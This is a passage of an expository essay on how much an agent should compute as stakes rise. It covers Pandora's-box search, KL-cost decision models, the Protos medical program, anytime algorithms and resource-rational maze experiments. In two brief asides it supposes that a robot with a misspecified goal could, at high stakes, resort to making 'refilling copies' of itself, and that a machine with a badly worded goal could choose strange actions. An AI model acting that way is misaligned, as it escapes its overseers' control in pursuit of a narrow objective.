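Weitzman calls many of his assumptions unrealistic. In his model, the searcher learns nothing from one box about the others, opens them one at a time and has no deadline. The table also assumes an endless supply of candidates from a distribution the agent knows. If the agent in the exponential case could think of only 50 candidates, a hundredfold rise in the stakes would increase the average search from about 40 draws to 50. An agent that kept coming up with variations on the same few ideas would face a similar limit.

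In Weitzman's model the searcher must also open a box before taking what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this rule and finds that both the order of the search and the stopping point can change. People often accept options they haven't examined, such as a job in a town they've never visited. With one box left and a fallback option worth y, opening the box first is better than taking it unopened only if k × E[(y − X)⁺] is greater than c, where k scales the stakes, X is the box's value before scaling and c is the cost of opening it. If the box is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 and the fallback is worth 0.1, the expectation is 0.005. At a cost of 0.01, the agent should take the box unopened when k is 1 but look inside first when k is 100, so the extra computation goes into checking an option the agent already intended to take.

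### Paying to depart from a default

In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) measure the work of thinking by how far an agent departs from what it would do without thinking. They take the idea from physics. Compressing a gas narrows down where each particle can be, and the work this takes grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the volume shrinks. Similarly, an agent starts with a default probability p₀ of choosing each option, and thinking changes that probability to p. This takes c units of work for each unit of information, and the amount of information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/p₀) over all the options.

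If U(x) is the value of option x at the original stakes, the best trade-off between value and cost is to choose x with probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(kU(x)/c).

The agent sticks to its default when k/c is close to zero and almost always picks the best option when k/c is very large. In between, its behaviour can change quickly. For example, if the ordinary options are all equally good and an odd option is worth 1 more, an agent that would choose the odd option 1% of the time by default chooses it 1.1% of the time when k/c is 0.1, 2.7% when k/c is 1, and 99.6% when k/c is 10.

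A low default probability gives only weak protection against such an option. The agent picks the 1% option half the time once k/c reaches 4.6, and an option with a default probability of one in a million half the time once k/c reaches 13.8. An option ten thousand times less likely by default therefore needs only three times the stakes. But an option with a default probability of zero stays at zero however high the stakes are. In this model, at least, an agent that cannot think of something will not start to do so because the decision is important.

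The amount of information the agent uses levels off as the stakes rise. In the example, it is about 0.01 units when k/c is 1 and 4.56 when k/c is 10. It can never exceed 4.61, the amount used when the agent chooses the odd option every time, so raising the stakes another thousandfold would add at most about 0.05 units.

Under the formula, the agent is more likely to choose an option with a higher score, however odd the option is. If the odd option were worth 1 less than the others, the agent would choose it less than once in two million decisions when k/c is 10. Higher stakes would then make the agent's behaviour more conventional. The model also leaves out how the agent learns what each option is worth, so it is better for showing how choices shift than for predicting how many steps a search will take.

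### When higher stakes add no search

Some decisions become more important without giving the agent any reason to think longer. The simplest example is a constant added to every payoff. If a consultant will receive a million dollars whichever supplier she recommends, the million should not affect how long she compares suppliers, because it raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

A hundredfold rise in dollars isn't always a hundredfold rise in value. Suppose an agent values money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of its total wealth adds the same value. Multiplying its wealth in every outcome by 100 then adds the same constant, log 100, to the value of each outcome. The differences between outcomes stay the same, so the agent should search no longer than before.

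As with the two identical sealed boxes, further thought is worthless when one option is at least as good as the others however the facts turn out. A patient choosing between two pills needn't deliberate if one is cheaper, safer and more effective, even if her life depends on the treatment.

Similarly, an agent should stop once it knows its candidate is the best possible, because the expected improvement from another draw is then zero. For this to happen, the objective must have a highest possible score, and the agent must be certain of having reached it. The robot whose cauldron counts as full at four buckets has such an objective but isn't certain the cauldron is full, so high enough stakes could still lead it to the refilling copies.

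Finally, the cost of thinking may rise along with the stakes, as it does for the doctor with a patient in intensive care. If both rise a hundredfold, k/c stays the same, and so does the best amount of computation.

### Why search may start with a jump

Even when more computation would eventually help, the first few steps may be worth nothing. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Whitmeyer (2024) explains the basic idea in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When an agent has a clear favourite, that option remains the best choice over a range of beliefs. Evidence that shifts the agent's beliefs only slightly leaves them inside this range, so the agent makes the same choice.

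Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that if the first bit of information is worth nothing and a larger amount is worth something, the value of information must increase at a growing rate somewhere in between. As the stakes rise, the best amount of search can therefore jump from nothing to a substantial amount.

When the known option in Hay and colleagues' model succeeds 80% of the time instead of half, even three successes out of three raise the estimate for the unknown option only to 4/5, which matches the known option but doesn't beat it. Three simulations are therefore worth nothing on their own, because they can't change the agent's choice. Four can, but five give the best return per simulation, so an agent that fixes the number in advance should run none until k/c reaches 525, and then run five. An agent that can give up after an early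 failure runs fewer simulations on hopeless cases, so it should start sooner, at a ratio of about 230, though it must still be prepared to run several.

*The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) analyses an agent that decides between two possibilities using a steady stream of weak evidence. The value of a little more evidence starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As evidence gets more expensive, the agent buys less of it, and at a certain price it suddenly stops buying any. The smallest amount worth buying costs, on average, more than 2.5% of what is at stake. Such an agent could do no searching across a wide range of low-stakes decisions and then search substantially once the stakes passed a certain point, so its behaviour in minor decisions would be a misleading guide to its behaviour in major ones.

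There is no such jump if the agent starts without a favourite. In the model, when the known option succeeds half the time, the two options begin level and a single simulation is enough to break the tie. Feit and Berman's marketers also start with no favourite between their two emails, so even a tiny test is worth something to them. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* points out that the 1984 result assumes a finite number of possible states of the world and of possible signals, and gives more general conditions under which the value of information still has a range of increasing returns. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), on companies that test large numbers of ideas, relies on a related result for normally distributed evidence and priors, in which the returns to a test typically increase with its size at first and then diminish.

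Whether a real agent's search starts gradually or with a jump also depends partly on whether a single step can ever be decisive. A single simulated game of Go rarely is, but a program looking for a counterexample to a conjecture may find one at any step. Whitmeyer proves that if the agent can choose the most useful information of any given amount, even a small first amount has positive value. In the example with the 80% option, learning the exact success rate of the other option is worth 0.02. A computation that has a 1% chance of revealing that rate, and otherwise reveals nothing, is worth a hundredth of that, or 0.0002, because the rare result is strong enough to change the decision. If the agent instead gets the least useful information of a given amount, a small first amount is almost always worthless.

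## A medical diagnosis program that weighs thinking against delay

When a doctor in intensive care stops to think, the patient may get worse, so the delay can harm the same outcome the doctor is trying to improve. Higher stakes increase both the harm from delay and the benefit of more computation, so they don't necessarily justify computing for longer.

*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes Protos, a program Horvitz built at Stanford to make decisions of this kind. An earlier paper, *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), introduces it with the case of a 75-year-old woman who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and the doctors do nothing, her heart may stop. If she isn't and they put her on a mechanical ventilator, she may take a long time to come off it and could die of pneumonia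 in the meantime. Protos has to estimate how likely respiratory failure is and decide how long to spend on that estimate.

### How Protos decides when to stop

Protos uses a belief network, a diagram of medical conditions and measurements whose links carry probabilities. Its intensive-care network has 37 variables. Given a patient's symptoms, the program can calculate the probability of any condition in the network, but the worst-case time for this grows exponentially with the network's size.

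The program therefore splits the calculation into subproblems and starts with those likely to contribute most. After solving each one, it has upper and lower bounds on the probability that the full calculation would give. In a typical run that Horvitz and colleagues report, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds.

The right treatment depends on which side of a threshold the probability falls. At the threshold, the two possible actions have equal expected value. Before each subproblem, Protos estimates whether solving it is worth the delay:

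1. It treats every probability between the bounds as equally likely and finds the best action at the midpoint.
2. It predicts how much closer the bounds would be after the next subproblem, and considers each place where the narrower range could fall.
3. For each place, it finds the best action at the new midpoint and the value of taking that action after the delay.
4. It averages these values and subtracts the value of acting now.

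If the result is positive, Protos solves the subproblem and repeats the estimate. Otherwise it recommends the action that looks best at the current midpoint. Like the rule in MGSS*, this one looks only one step ahead and can therefore stop too early, so Horvitz added an option to look several subproblems ahead when the next one seems worthless.

### Two patients with very low blood pressure

In one of Horvitz's examples, a patient suddenly has extremely low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. A doctor has narrowed the cause to two conditions. In hypovolemia, the patient has too little blood in circulation and needs fluids. In left-ventricular failure, the heart's main pumping chamber is weak, and the doctor may give a drug that removes fluid. Either treatment can threaten the life of a patient who needs the other.

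| | Patient has hypovolemia | Patient has heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for hypovolemia | 1.00, falling by 0.01% a second | 0.05 |
| Treat for heart failure | 0.40 | 0.20, falling by 0.1% a second |

These values rate how bad each outcome is by comparing it to a gamble. A value of 0.20 means the patient would be indifferent between that outcome and a 20% chance of escaping the crisis completely, with an 80% chance of dying at once. The utility model is time-dependent because two of the values each fall until the right treatment is worth no more than the wrong one.

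If p is the probability of heart failure, treating for it is better at the outset when

0.20p + 0.40(1 − p) > 0.05p + 1.00(1 − p),

which means when p is above 0.80.

Suppose, with invented bounds, that Protos has placed p between 0.55 and 0.95, and that another 36 seconds of computation would halve the gap. The midpoint is 0.75, so the program would currently recommend treating for hypovolemia. After 36 seconds, the midpoint could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, and only the top of that range would change the treatment. The chance of a better choice raises the expected value by about 0.0035, while the delay lowers it by about 0.0009, so the program should continue. If the values in the table fell ten times as fast, the delay would lower the expected value by about 0.0088. The threshold would also rise to 0.86 in that time, because treatment for heart failure would become less beneficial,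 so the extra computation couldn't change the decision. The program should then recommend treatment for hypovolemia immediately.

In Horvitz's run, Protos solved one of 108 subproblems and recommended treatment for hypovolemia after 9 seconds. The upper bound on p had already dropped below the threshold, so the other 107 subproblems could not have changed the recommendation. Solving all 108 would have taken 865 seconds. Horvitz puts the value of the treatment at 0.72 after 9 seconds and 0.66 after 865. These figures imply that the full calculation would have put p at about 0.295, since 0.295 × 0.05 + 0.705 × 1.00 is 0.72. After 865 seconds, the 1.00 would have fallen to 0.92.

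For a second patient, Horvitz doubled the rate at which delay harms someone with hypovolemia. Protos stopped after 89 seconds and 11 subproblems, while the threshold still lay between the bounds, and again recommended treating hypovolemia. An instant and complete calculation would have favoured treating heart failure, at a value of 0.23. By that standard, the program chose the wrong treatment, but its choice was still worth 0.21. Completing all 108 subproblems first would have reduced the value to 0.18, and by then treating hypovolemia would have been the better choice anyway.

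We can learn little about medicine from these examples. Horvitz and an emergency-room physician chose the values for illustration, and he assumed higher stakes and faster losses than doctors usually face. He also scored each decision using the network's own probabilities, so the results show the benefit of stopping early if the network is right, not that patients would do better. A modern computer would presumably finish all 108 subproblems so quickly that the question of stopping early wouldn't arise.

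### Anytime algorithms and the best moment to stop

Protos can stop at any time because it uses an anytime algorithm of the kind Dean and Boddy described. The performance profile of such an algorithm gives the quality of its answer as a function of running time.

For example, heapsort sorts a file faster than shellsort, but Horvitz counts a half-finished heapsort as worthless, so its profile stays at zero until it jumps at the end. Shellsort's profile climbs gradually because an interrupted shellsort leaves the file partly in order. Shellsort is safer if someone may need the file early, and heapsort is better if there is certain to be enough time to finish.

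Shlomo Zilberstein extended the idea to systems with several parts, in which one algorithm's answer is the next one's input. For example, a robot that spends longer interpreting a camera image has less time left to plan its route. According to Russell and Subramanian, Zilberstein and Russell found that, for many such systems, the computation needed to divide a given amount of time among the parts grows only in proportion to the system's size.

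For a single algorithm, the best stopping time comes from comparing its profile with the cost of delay. Horvitz works this out for a profile that rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose the quality of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the speed of improvement, and each second of delay costs d. If the decision has stakes k,

net value = k(1 − e^(−rt)) − dt.

The agent should stop when another second would add exactly as much as it costs. At that point kr × e^(−rt) = d, which gives

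t = (1/r) × ln(kr/d).

If kr is no greater than d, the agent should act at once. With r = 0.02, which halves the remaining shortfall in quality about every 35 seconds, the formula gives these times:

| Decision | Stakes, k | Cost per second, d | Best stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 0.001 | 150 seconds |
| Important, but can wait | 100 | 0.001 | 380 seconds |
| Important and urgent | 100 | 0.1 | 150 seconds |
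| Important and very urgent | 100 | 1 | 35 seconds |

The routine decision and the important, urgent one have the same ratio k/d, so the best thinking time is 150 seconds for both. The best response to an emergency may be as quick and familiar as one to a routine problem, even though far more is at stake. If the harm from delay rises faster than the stakes, the emergency response should be even quicker.

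Protos behaves the same way. Delay reduces the values in the treatment table by a percentage, so multiplying all four values by 100 also multiplies both the benefit of each subproblem and the loss from delay by 100. The threshold stays at 0.80, and the program stops at the same moment.

By contrast, a patient whose condition is stable may be deciding whether to have an operation some time next year. Another week of reading and second opinions takes about as much time and money whether the operation is minor or could kill her, so she has good reason to search longer when her life is at stake. Higher stakes therefore lengthen the search when thinking uses up something separate from the outcome, such as wages or electricity, but not when every minute takes away a fixed share of the outcome's value.

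An agent can also do much of its thinking before an emergency. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that a program could use idle time to analyze how its calculations usually progress, and Protos can fall back on a recommendation prepared in advance. A quick response may therefore come from a long search, and that earlier search is worth more if emergencies are important. In a hospital, the prepared response is usually the standard treatment, but for a machine with a badly worded goal, it could be as strange as anything the machine would find with more time to search.

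### Programs for tasks with deadlines

Some tasks cost nothing to think about until a deadline arrives, after which an answer is worthless. Russell and Subramanian study agents that choose among several decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, meaning the expected value of the action it recommends. The bounded-optimal program depends on the kind of time pressure:

- With a known deadline, the agent should run the single best procedure that will finish in time.
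- If each second has a fixed cost, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that cost.
- If the deadline is uncertain, it may do best to run several procedures in turn, starting with a quick and rough one so that it has something ready.

Suppose one procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, a second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. If the deadline is 10 seconds away, the agent should run the third. If the deadline could fall at any moment in those 10 seconds with equal probability, the third procedure has a 70% chance of being too late, and its expected value is only 0.21. Running the first and then the second gives 0.25. (So does running the second alone, so this example doesn't yet show the advantage of a sequence.)

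The advantage appears in a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postal code on each letter before the next letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a slower neural network reads more accurately, and gave the sorter 40 networks with different running times. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The difference grew as the arrival times became less regular.

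Multiplying every quality by 100 doesn't change which program is best under a known or an uncertain deadline, because it multiplies every program's value by the same factor. For example, a student who would use the full hour for a minor test can't spend any longer on a final that also lasts an hour.

Because bounded optimality is so hard to achieve, Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, its worst-case performance would be at least as good as that of any rival on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex problems. The factor can't grow with the complexity of the problems. Such a program needs only a faster computer to match the best design, but the guarantee doesn't cover simple problems and means little in practice if the factor is enormous.

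They also show how to build one program that meets the standard under many kinds of time pressure. It runs a program designed for a 1-second deadline, then one for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the real deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The 8-second program does at least as well as the best program for 5 seconds, and running the first four programs takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes them in 3.75 seconds, before the deadline. The same speedup is enough for any deadline, because the total running time is always less than four times the deadline.

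When there is no deadline but each second of delay makes the outcome worse, someone still has to set how good an answer the combined program must reach before it stops, and the right level depends on how much harm each second does. The result also assumes that delay never changes which of two actions is better. That assumption fails for Horvitz's second patient, for whom the better treatment changed while the program was calculating.

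### How much time to spend planning the computation

Deciding how to compute also takes time that the agent could spend on the problem itself. Horvitz lists the ideal share of resources for this metareasoning among the questions his dissertation leaves for future research.

With a fixed deadline, it is easy to work out an upper limit. If planning makes the rest of the computation s times as fast, and the agent has T seconds in all, planning pays only if it takes less than

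T × (1 − 1/s).

An agent that can double its speed by planning should be willing to spend up to half its time planning. If planning makes the computation only 10% faster, the limit is about 9%.

When delay is harmful but there is no deadline, the limit also depends on urgency. In the earlier table, planning that doubled r would be worth doing if it took up to 83 seconds in the routine case, 198 seconds in the important case that can wait, and only 25 seconds in the very urgent one. No single share is right for every problem, and an agent often won't know how much planning would help until it has done some.

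Protos spends little time on planning. Its estimate before each subproblem uses a ready-made formula, which takes far less time than solving the subproblem. The program can also start with a rougher check based on averages from earlier cases, and act at once if further analysis seems pointless.

Horvitz compared Protos with a simpler rule that keeps calculating until both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. For the first patient with low blood pressure, the two rules stopped at the same moment. For the second, the simpler rule achieved 0.20, against 0.21 for Protos and 0.18 for the full calculation, so it provided most of the benefit. But in a case involving pneumonia and congestive heart failure, Protos did better than the full calculation by 0.06 and the simpler rule by 0.04. The extra planning seems to help most when the evidence would take a long time to settle the decision.

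In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents that must make this choice repeatedly while the world changes around them. A drone, for instance, has to use power to hold its position while it thinks, or else let the wind move it. They prove that finding the best way to alternate between thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem. It still takes appreciably more computation, and the agent might have to solve the original problem completely before it could formulate the question of how long to think about it. The agent would also need to know in advance how its planning would unfold.

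Their practical methods therefore fall back on a single-step rule, as MGSS* and Protos do. The agent applies the rule again at every step, so it can still think for a long time. In experiments on several artificial problems, these methods did especially well where good decisions about when to think could help most.

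## A planning game that shows how far people look ahead

Programs such as MGSS* and Protos can list every computation they perform, so anyone can check whether they stopped at the right moment. This is much harder to check for people, because they leave things out when they describe their thinking aloud, and many lines of thought lead to the same decision. Some psychologists have therefore built a planning game in which players must click on a location, usually for a fee, to find out what it is worth. Each click stands for one thought about the future, and a computer records every click.

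The game is a test of resource-rational analysis, the attempt to explain human thinking as the best use of limited resources. In practice this is a procedure, which Wesslen, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations*, divide into five steps:

1. State the problem that the mind has to solve.
2. List the computations it can perform and what each one costs.
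3. Work out which strategy does best after subtracting those costs.
4. Compare that strategy with what people do.
5. Where the two differ, revise the assumptions and start again.

Their example is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to the number people started from. Suppose someone estimates when a bus will arrive by making a first guess and adjusting it in small steps. Each adjustment takes time and usually brings the estimate closer to the truth. The best strategy is to stop when another adjustment isn't worth the time, which leaves the estimate a little too close to the first guess. The bias should therefore grow when time matters more and shrink when errors matter more. Lieder and his colleagues tested this with bus arrivals in four scenarios, and the size of the bias did vary with both factors.

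### The maze and its best strategy

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues gave players a maze to cross in three moves. The first move has three options, the second has one and the last has two, which makes six routes through 12 locations. Each location is worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability, and players collect the points along the route they choose. The values start out hidden, and players lose 1 point for each one they click to reveal. They can stop clicking and set off whenever they like.

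The researchers recruited 60 online workers, excluded nine who had not followed or understood the instructions, and gave the rest 30 mazes each. Players had to spend at least seven seconds on every maze, so rushing gained them little and the fee was the main cost of looking.

At the start, every route is worth 0 on average. Half the time, the first click reveals a gain, which averages 7.5 points. If it reveals a loss, the player can take another route. The click therefore raises the expected score by 3.75 points, before the 1-point deduction for clicking. Later clicks are harder to value because their worth depends on what the player might do afterwards.

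Callaway and colleagues found the best strategy by working backwards. When nothing is hidden, the player takes the best route. When one location is hidden, the player compares clicking with stopping. Suppose the best fully revealed route is worth 15, and another route has two revealed gains of 5 and one hidden location. If the hidden value is 10, which happens a quarter of the time, the second route is worth 20 and the player gains 5 points by switching. No other value improves the result. The click is therefore worth 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the game charges for it, so the player should click. The computer then uses these answers to solve mazes with two hidden locations, then three, and so on. Each location can be hidden or show one of four values, so even this small maze has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible situations.

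### How closely people matched it

Players scored 6.54 points per maze on average, about 70% of the 9.33 that the best strategy achieves. They took the best route given what they had uncovered in 98.6% of mazes, so almost all their lost points came from how they searched. Players made the wrong decision about where to click or when to stop 45% of the time, by the standard of the best strategy. But many of these errors were small, and their decisions had 86.8% of the highest possible value. About 65% of the errors were clicks on the wrong location, 28% were stopping too early and 6% were stopping too late.

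Players also resembled the best strategy in some of the details. They clicked on a route that looked best so far 82% of the time, and the best strategy did so every time in the simulations that the researchers inspected. As players uncovered more of the maze, they became more willing to settle for a route of a given value. This is sensible because the remaining clicks are worth less, but a satisficer with a fixed threshold for "good enough" would not do it.

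Players differed most clearly from the best strategy in the order of their search. They preferred to inspect the first step of a route over the second, by 72.6% to 10.0%, although the best strategy favors neither. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies psychological theories of this kind to language models, suggests that people may imagine events in order by default. In everyday life, people often can't tell which situations they could reach until they have imagined the steps that lead there.

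Players dropped this habit when they had good reason to. In a second experiment, the locations at one end of the maze held gains and losses of 24 or 48 points, and those at the other end held only 2 or 4. Players made 95% of their first clicks at the far end when the large values were there, and 99.7% at the near end when the large values were there instead. The instructions told players where the large values were, so this shows that people can use such information, not that they would discover it themselves.

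Individual players' agreement with the best strategy also varied widely, from 0% to about 81%. The best strategy predicted people's clicks better than several standard search methods did, but on one common measure of fit it improved on random clicking by only 11.5%. This is partly because many clicks in a symmetrical maze are interchangeable, so no model could predict which of them a player would make.

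Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) ran a larger set of experiments in which most players had to wait three seconds for each click instead of paying a fee. They again found that people planned broadly as the best strategy would, and that no single rule of thumb described them as well across different mazes. The same held when players acted as travel agents and typed city names to see hotel prices, as long as the model allowed for their preference for looking forwards.

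One of their results also bears on the third premise, that more search yields stranger candidates. When clicks are expensive, the best strategy concentrates on the leading route, since even a modest lead justifies stopping. When clicks are cheap, only an exceptional route justifies stopping early, and an unexplored route is more likely to be exceptional than one that already looks fairly good. Players who clicked more did spend a smaller share of their clicks on the leading route. Higher stakes relative to cost should therefore make the search broader as well as longer. But the result for players was a correlation between individuals, not an effect of changing the stakes. The screen also showed every route from the start, so a broader search could find a neglected route but not one that the designers had left out.

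### A hundredfold wider range of rewards

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, varied both the stakes and the fee for each click. In their narrow-range mazes, each location held a gain or loss of 2, 4 or 6 points. In the wide-range mazes, the smallest gains and losses were 50 points and the largest loss was 1,000. The published list has no gain of 1,000, which is probably an error. With or without that gain, the rewards were spread roughly a hundred times as widely as in the narrow-range mazes. The researchers randomly assigned 208 online workers to four groups, and each person played 35 rounds.

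| Range of rewards | Price of a click | Stakes-to-cost ratio (lowest = 1) | Average clicks per round | Trend over 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 1 | 0.64 | Falling |
| Narrow | 1 | 5 | 2.59 | Falling |
| Wide | 5 | about 100 | 5.58 | Rising |
| Wide | 1 | about 500 | 5.69 | Rising |

This is good evidence that the second premise holds for people. Players with the wide range clicked nearly nine times as often as players with the narrow one at a price of 5, and more than twice as often at a price of 1. Each click reveals a location's exact value, so the wider range didn't also make the options easier to tell apart, as it can when the evidence is noisy.

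The price of a click mattered only when the range was narrow. In the narrow-range maze, a click reveals a gain half the time, and that gain averages 4 points, so a click can't raise the expected score by more than 2 points. At a price of 5, it is best never to click, but at a price of 1 the first click is worth making. In the wide-range maze, the first click is worth at least 160 points, so a player has little reason to care whether it costs 1 or 5.

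He and colleagues left out 15 people who never clicked in any round. Some of them may have been in the group for which never clicking was best, in which case the average of 0.64 is too high. The averages also include the early rounds, before players had learned how much they gained by clicking. In the wide-range mazes, another click was probably still worth far more than 5 points after players had clicked on five or six locations, so these players may have been searching too little.

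Players earned only 0.2 cents a point, so average bonuses were $1.79 and $2.08 in the wide-range groups and 2 cents and 10 cents in the narrow-range groups. Experiments that vary the payment itself could test whether people respond in the same way to much larger sums.

### Learning which computations to select

In *Learning to Select Computations*, Callaway and colleagues describe how a program can learn a rule that does nearly as well as working through 244 million situations before crossing a maze. The rule is much simpler than that method, which no person uses.

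The rule starts from two quantities that are easier to calculate than the true value of a computation. One is the single-step benefit that MGSS* uses, which assumes that the agent acts immediately afterwards and is often too low. The other is the benefit of knowing everything before acting, which is usually too high. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the true benefit lies between the two. Because the upper limit can be very loose, the rule adds a third quantity, the benefit of knowing everything relevant to the particular matter that the computation is about. It then combines them:

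estimated value = w₁ × (benefit if the agent acts next) + w₂ × (benefit of knowing everything) + w₃ × (benefit of knowing everything relevant) − w₄ × cost.

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, since one computation may lead to others that also have costs. The program tries different weights on thousands of practice problems and keeps the ones that give the best results after subtracting costs. On a new problem, it performs the computation with the highest estimated value, and it stops when no estimate is above zero.

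The main example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time to run only a limited number of weather simulations. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that suffers heavy damage costs 20. At first, each city has a 10% chance of heavy damage, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and she should evacuate. If one simulation predicts no heavy damage, the chance falls to 5% and the expected cost of not evacuating falls to 1, the same as the cost of evacuating. If a second simulation also predicts no heavy damage, the chance falls to 3.3% and the expected cost to 0.67, which is less than the cost of evacuating.

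A rule that looks one step ahead therefore gives the first simulation of every city a value of zero and has no basis for choosing where to begin. But two simulations of the same city have an 85.5% chance of both predicting no heavy damage, so together they are worth about 0.29. The learned rule can account for this because it gives some weight to the benefit of knowing more.

In a task with two to five options, the rule achieved 99.1% of the best possible score, against about 91% for the one-step rule. In planning problems two or three moves deep, it achieved 98.4%. Deeper problems had no such comparison because working out the best strategy would have taken more than six hours. The rule took a few milliseconds to choose each tornado simulation, while a simulation might take from 15 minutes to 16 hours to run, so metareasoning was well worth the time it took, at least in this invented emergency.

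The best weights depend on how large the stakes are relative to the penalty for each computation. Callaway and colleagues compared the formula with the true value of computation in a simpler task, where the agent predicted a yes-or-no outcome. When each computation subtracted 0.001 from the agent's reward, the formula fitted best with most of the weight on the benefit of knowing everything, but when the penalty was 0.1, all the weight went to the one-step benefit. Lowering the penalty has the same effect as raising the stakes, so an agent trained on important problems should learn to look further ahead than one trained on trivial ones. An agent trained only on trivial problems would still search more when the stakes rose, because its estimates of the benefits would rise too, but it would probably stop too early.

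### Criticisms of resource-rational analysis

Almost any behaviour can count as the best use of limited resources if researchers can choose afterwards how burdensome thinking is. When players inspected the steps of a route in order, Callaway and colleagues suggested that imagining later steps might take more effort. In *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, He and Lieder (2023) fitted 86 models of learning to the clicks of 382 players. Where planning brought little benefit, people ended up planning less than the best strategy would, so the researchers concluded that people must find planning more burdensome than the models assumed. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study measured the extra burden independently.

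The usual reply is that revising the assumptions is part of the method, and that the revised model makes new predictions that can fail. This seems fair where experimenters set the costs. The fee for a click was known in advance, and it would have counted against the theory if players had ignored the large rewards at the end of the maze, or had clicked just as often when there was almost nothing to win. The reply is less convincing when the theory fits the data only if we assume a hidden mental cost.

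The best strategy may also be too hard for anyone to find. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, a 2020 paper on teaching people to plan better, describes finding it as exponentially more complex than the planning task itself. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the maze assumes that choosing the best computations takes the agent no time or effort, an assumption that bounded optimality was meant to avoid.

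Supporters can answer that the theory describes which strategy people use, not how they arrived at it, just as a physicist can describe a thrown ball's path without supposing that the thrower solved equations. The learned rule for choosing simulations also shows that an agent can come close to the best strategy without calculating it, but it doesn't explain how people do so. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* lists the lack of such an explanation among the limits of the 2022 study. Another limit is that moves in the mazes always had the expected result. When events are unpredictable, planning far ahead can waste effort because a surprise may make the plan irrelevant.

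People may just follow rules that have worked before, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. In the comparison of 86 models, those in which players gradually shift towards strategies that have worked well best fit 41% of people. Models with no learning best fit another 34%. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024), players faced mazes with an unusual best strategy that they were unlikely to know already. Fewer than 1% used it in the first round, and about 29% did after 120 rounds.

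In *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, He and Lieder (2025) used the same data to test whether players work out what they would earn by stopping now, as an agent doing explicit metareasoning would. A model with this feature best explained only about 9% of players, and they did worse than the others. They averaged 0.43 clicks per round, compared with 1.70 for everyone else and 1.67 for the best strategy. None of the models learned as fast as people did, so they still lack some part of human learning.

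Learned rules are compatible with resource-rational analysis if experience leads people to good ones. But if people rely on learned rules, the effect of higher stakes depends on practice. The players in the wide-range mazes had 35 rounds in which to learn that clicking was worthwhile. They saw their score after every move, and nobody switched from low stakes to high ones partway through. Someone deciding whether to have a dangerous operation gets no practice rounds and has to rely on search habits formed in smaller decisions.

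## Students offered more than a month's income for a right answer

The players in the planning game had plenty of practice and little money to win. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi no practice rounds, but offered some of them far more money, 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $130) for a right answer. The median student earned 12,000 shillings a month and spent 10,000. The other students could win 130 shillings, a normal payment for a laboratory experiment.

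Economists often dismiss laboratory findings of irrational behaviour by saying that people would get the answer right if enough money depended on it. To test this, Enke and colleagues chose four well-known mistakes that people make on questions with a correct answer:

- Base-rate neglect. One percent of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. If a woman's mammogram is positive, the chance that she has cancer is only about 7.8%, but most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is.
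- Errors in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. A friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. People should turn over the 8 and the brown card, but many turn over the green one.
- Intuitive errors in the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, when it costs 5.
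- Anchoring. Students produced an arbitrary number between 19 and 81 from their phone number and year of birth. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the time.

The first two tasks also had easier versions. One gave the mammogram figures as counts of women, with a diagram, and the other asked which customers in a bar to check for underage drinking. This made six tasks in all.

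Each student first answered two questions on one of the mistakes for no bonus. They learned only afterwards that they could win money on two questions about a different mistake, one of which the experimenters would pick at random for payment. Enke and colleagues assigned whole sessions at random to the small bonus (636 students) or the large one (600), because the people running the laboratory worried that students in the same room would compare their payments. The unpaid questions always came first, so comparing a bonus with no bonus is less reliable than comparing the two bonuses.

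### Forty percent more time for almost the same answers

Students spent about as long on a question with the small bonus as with no bonus. With the large bonus, they spent 39% longer on average.

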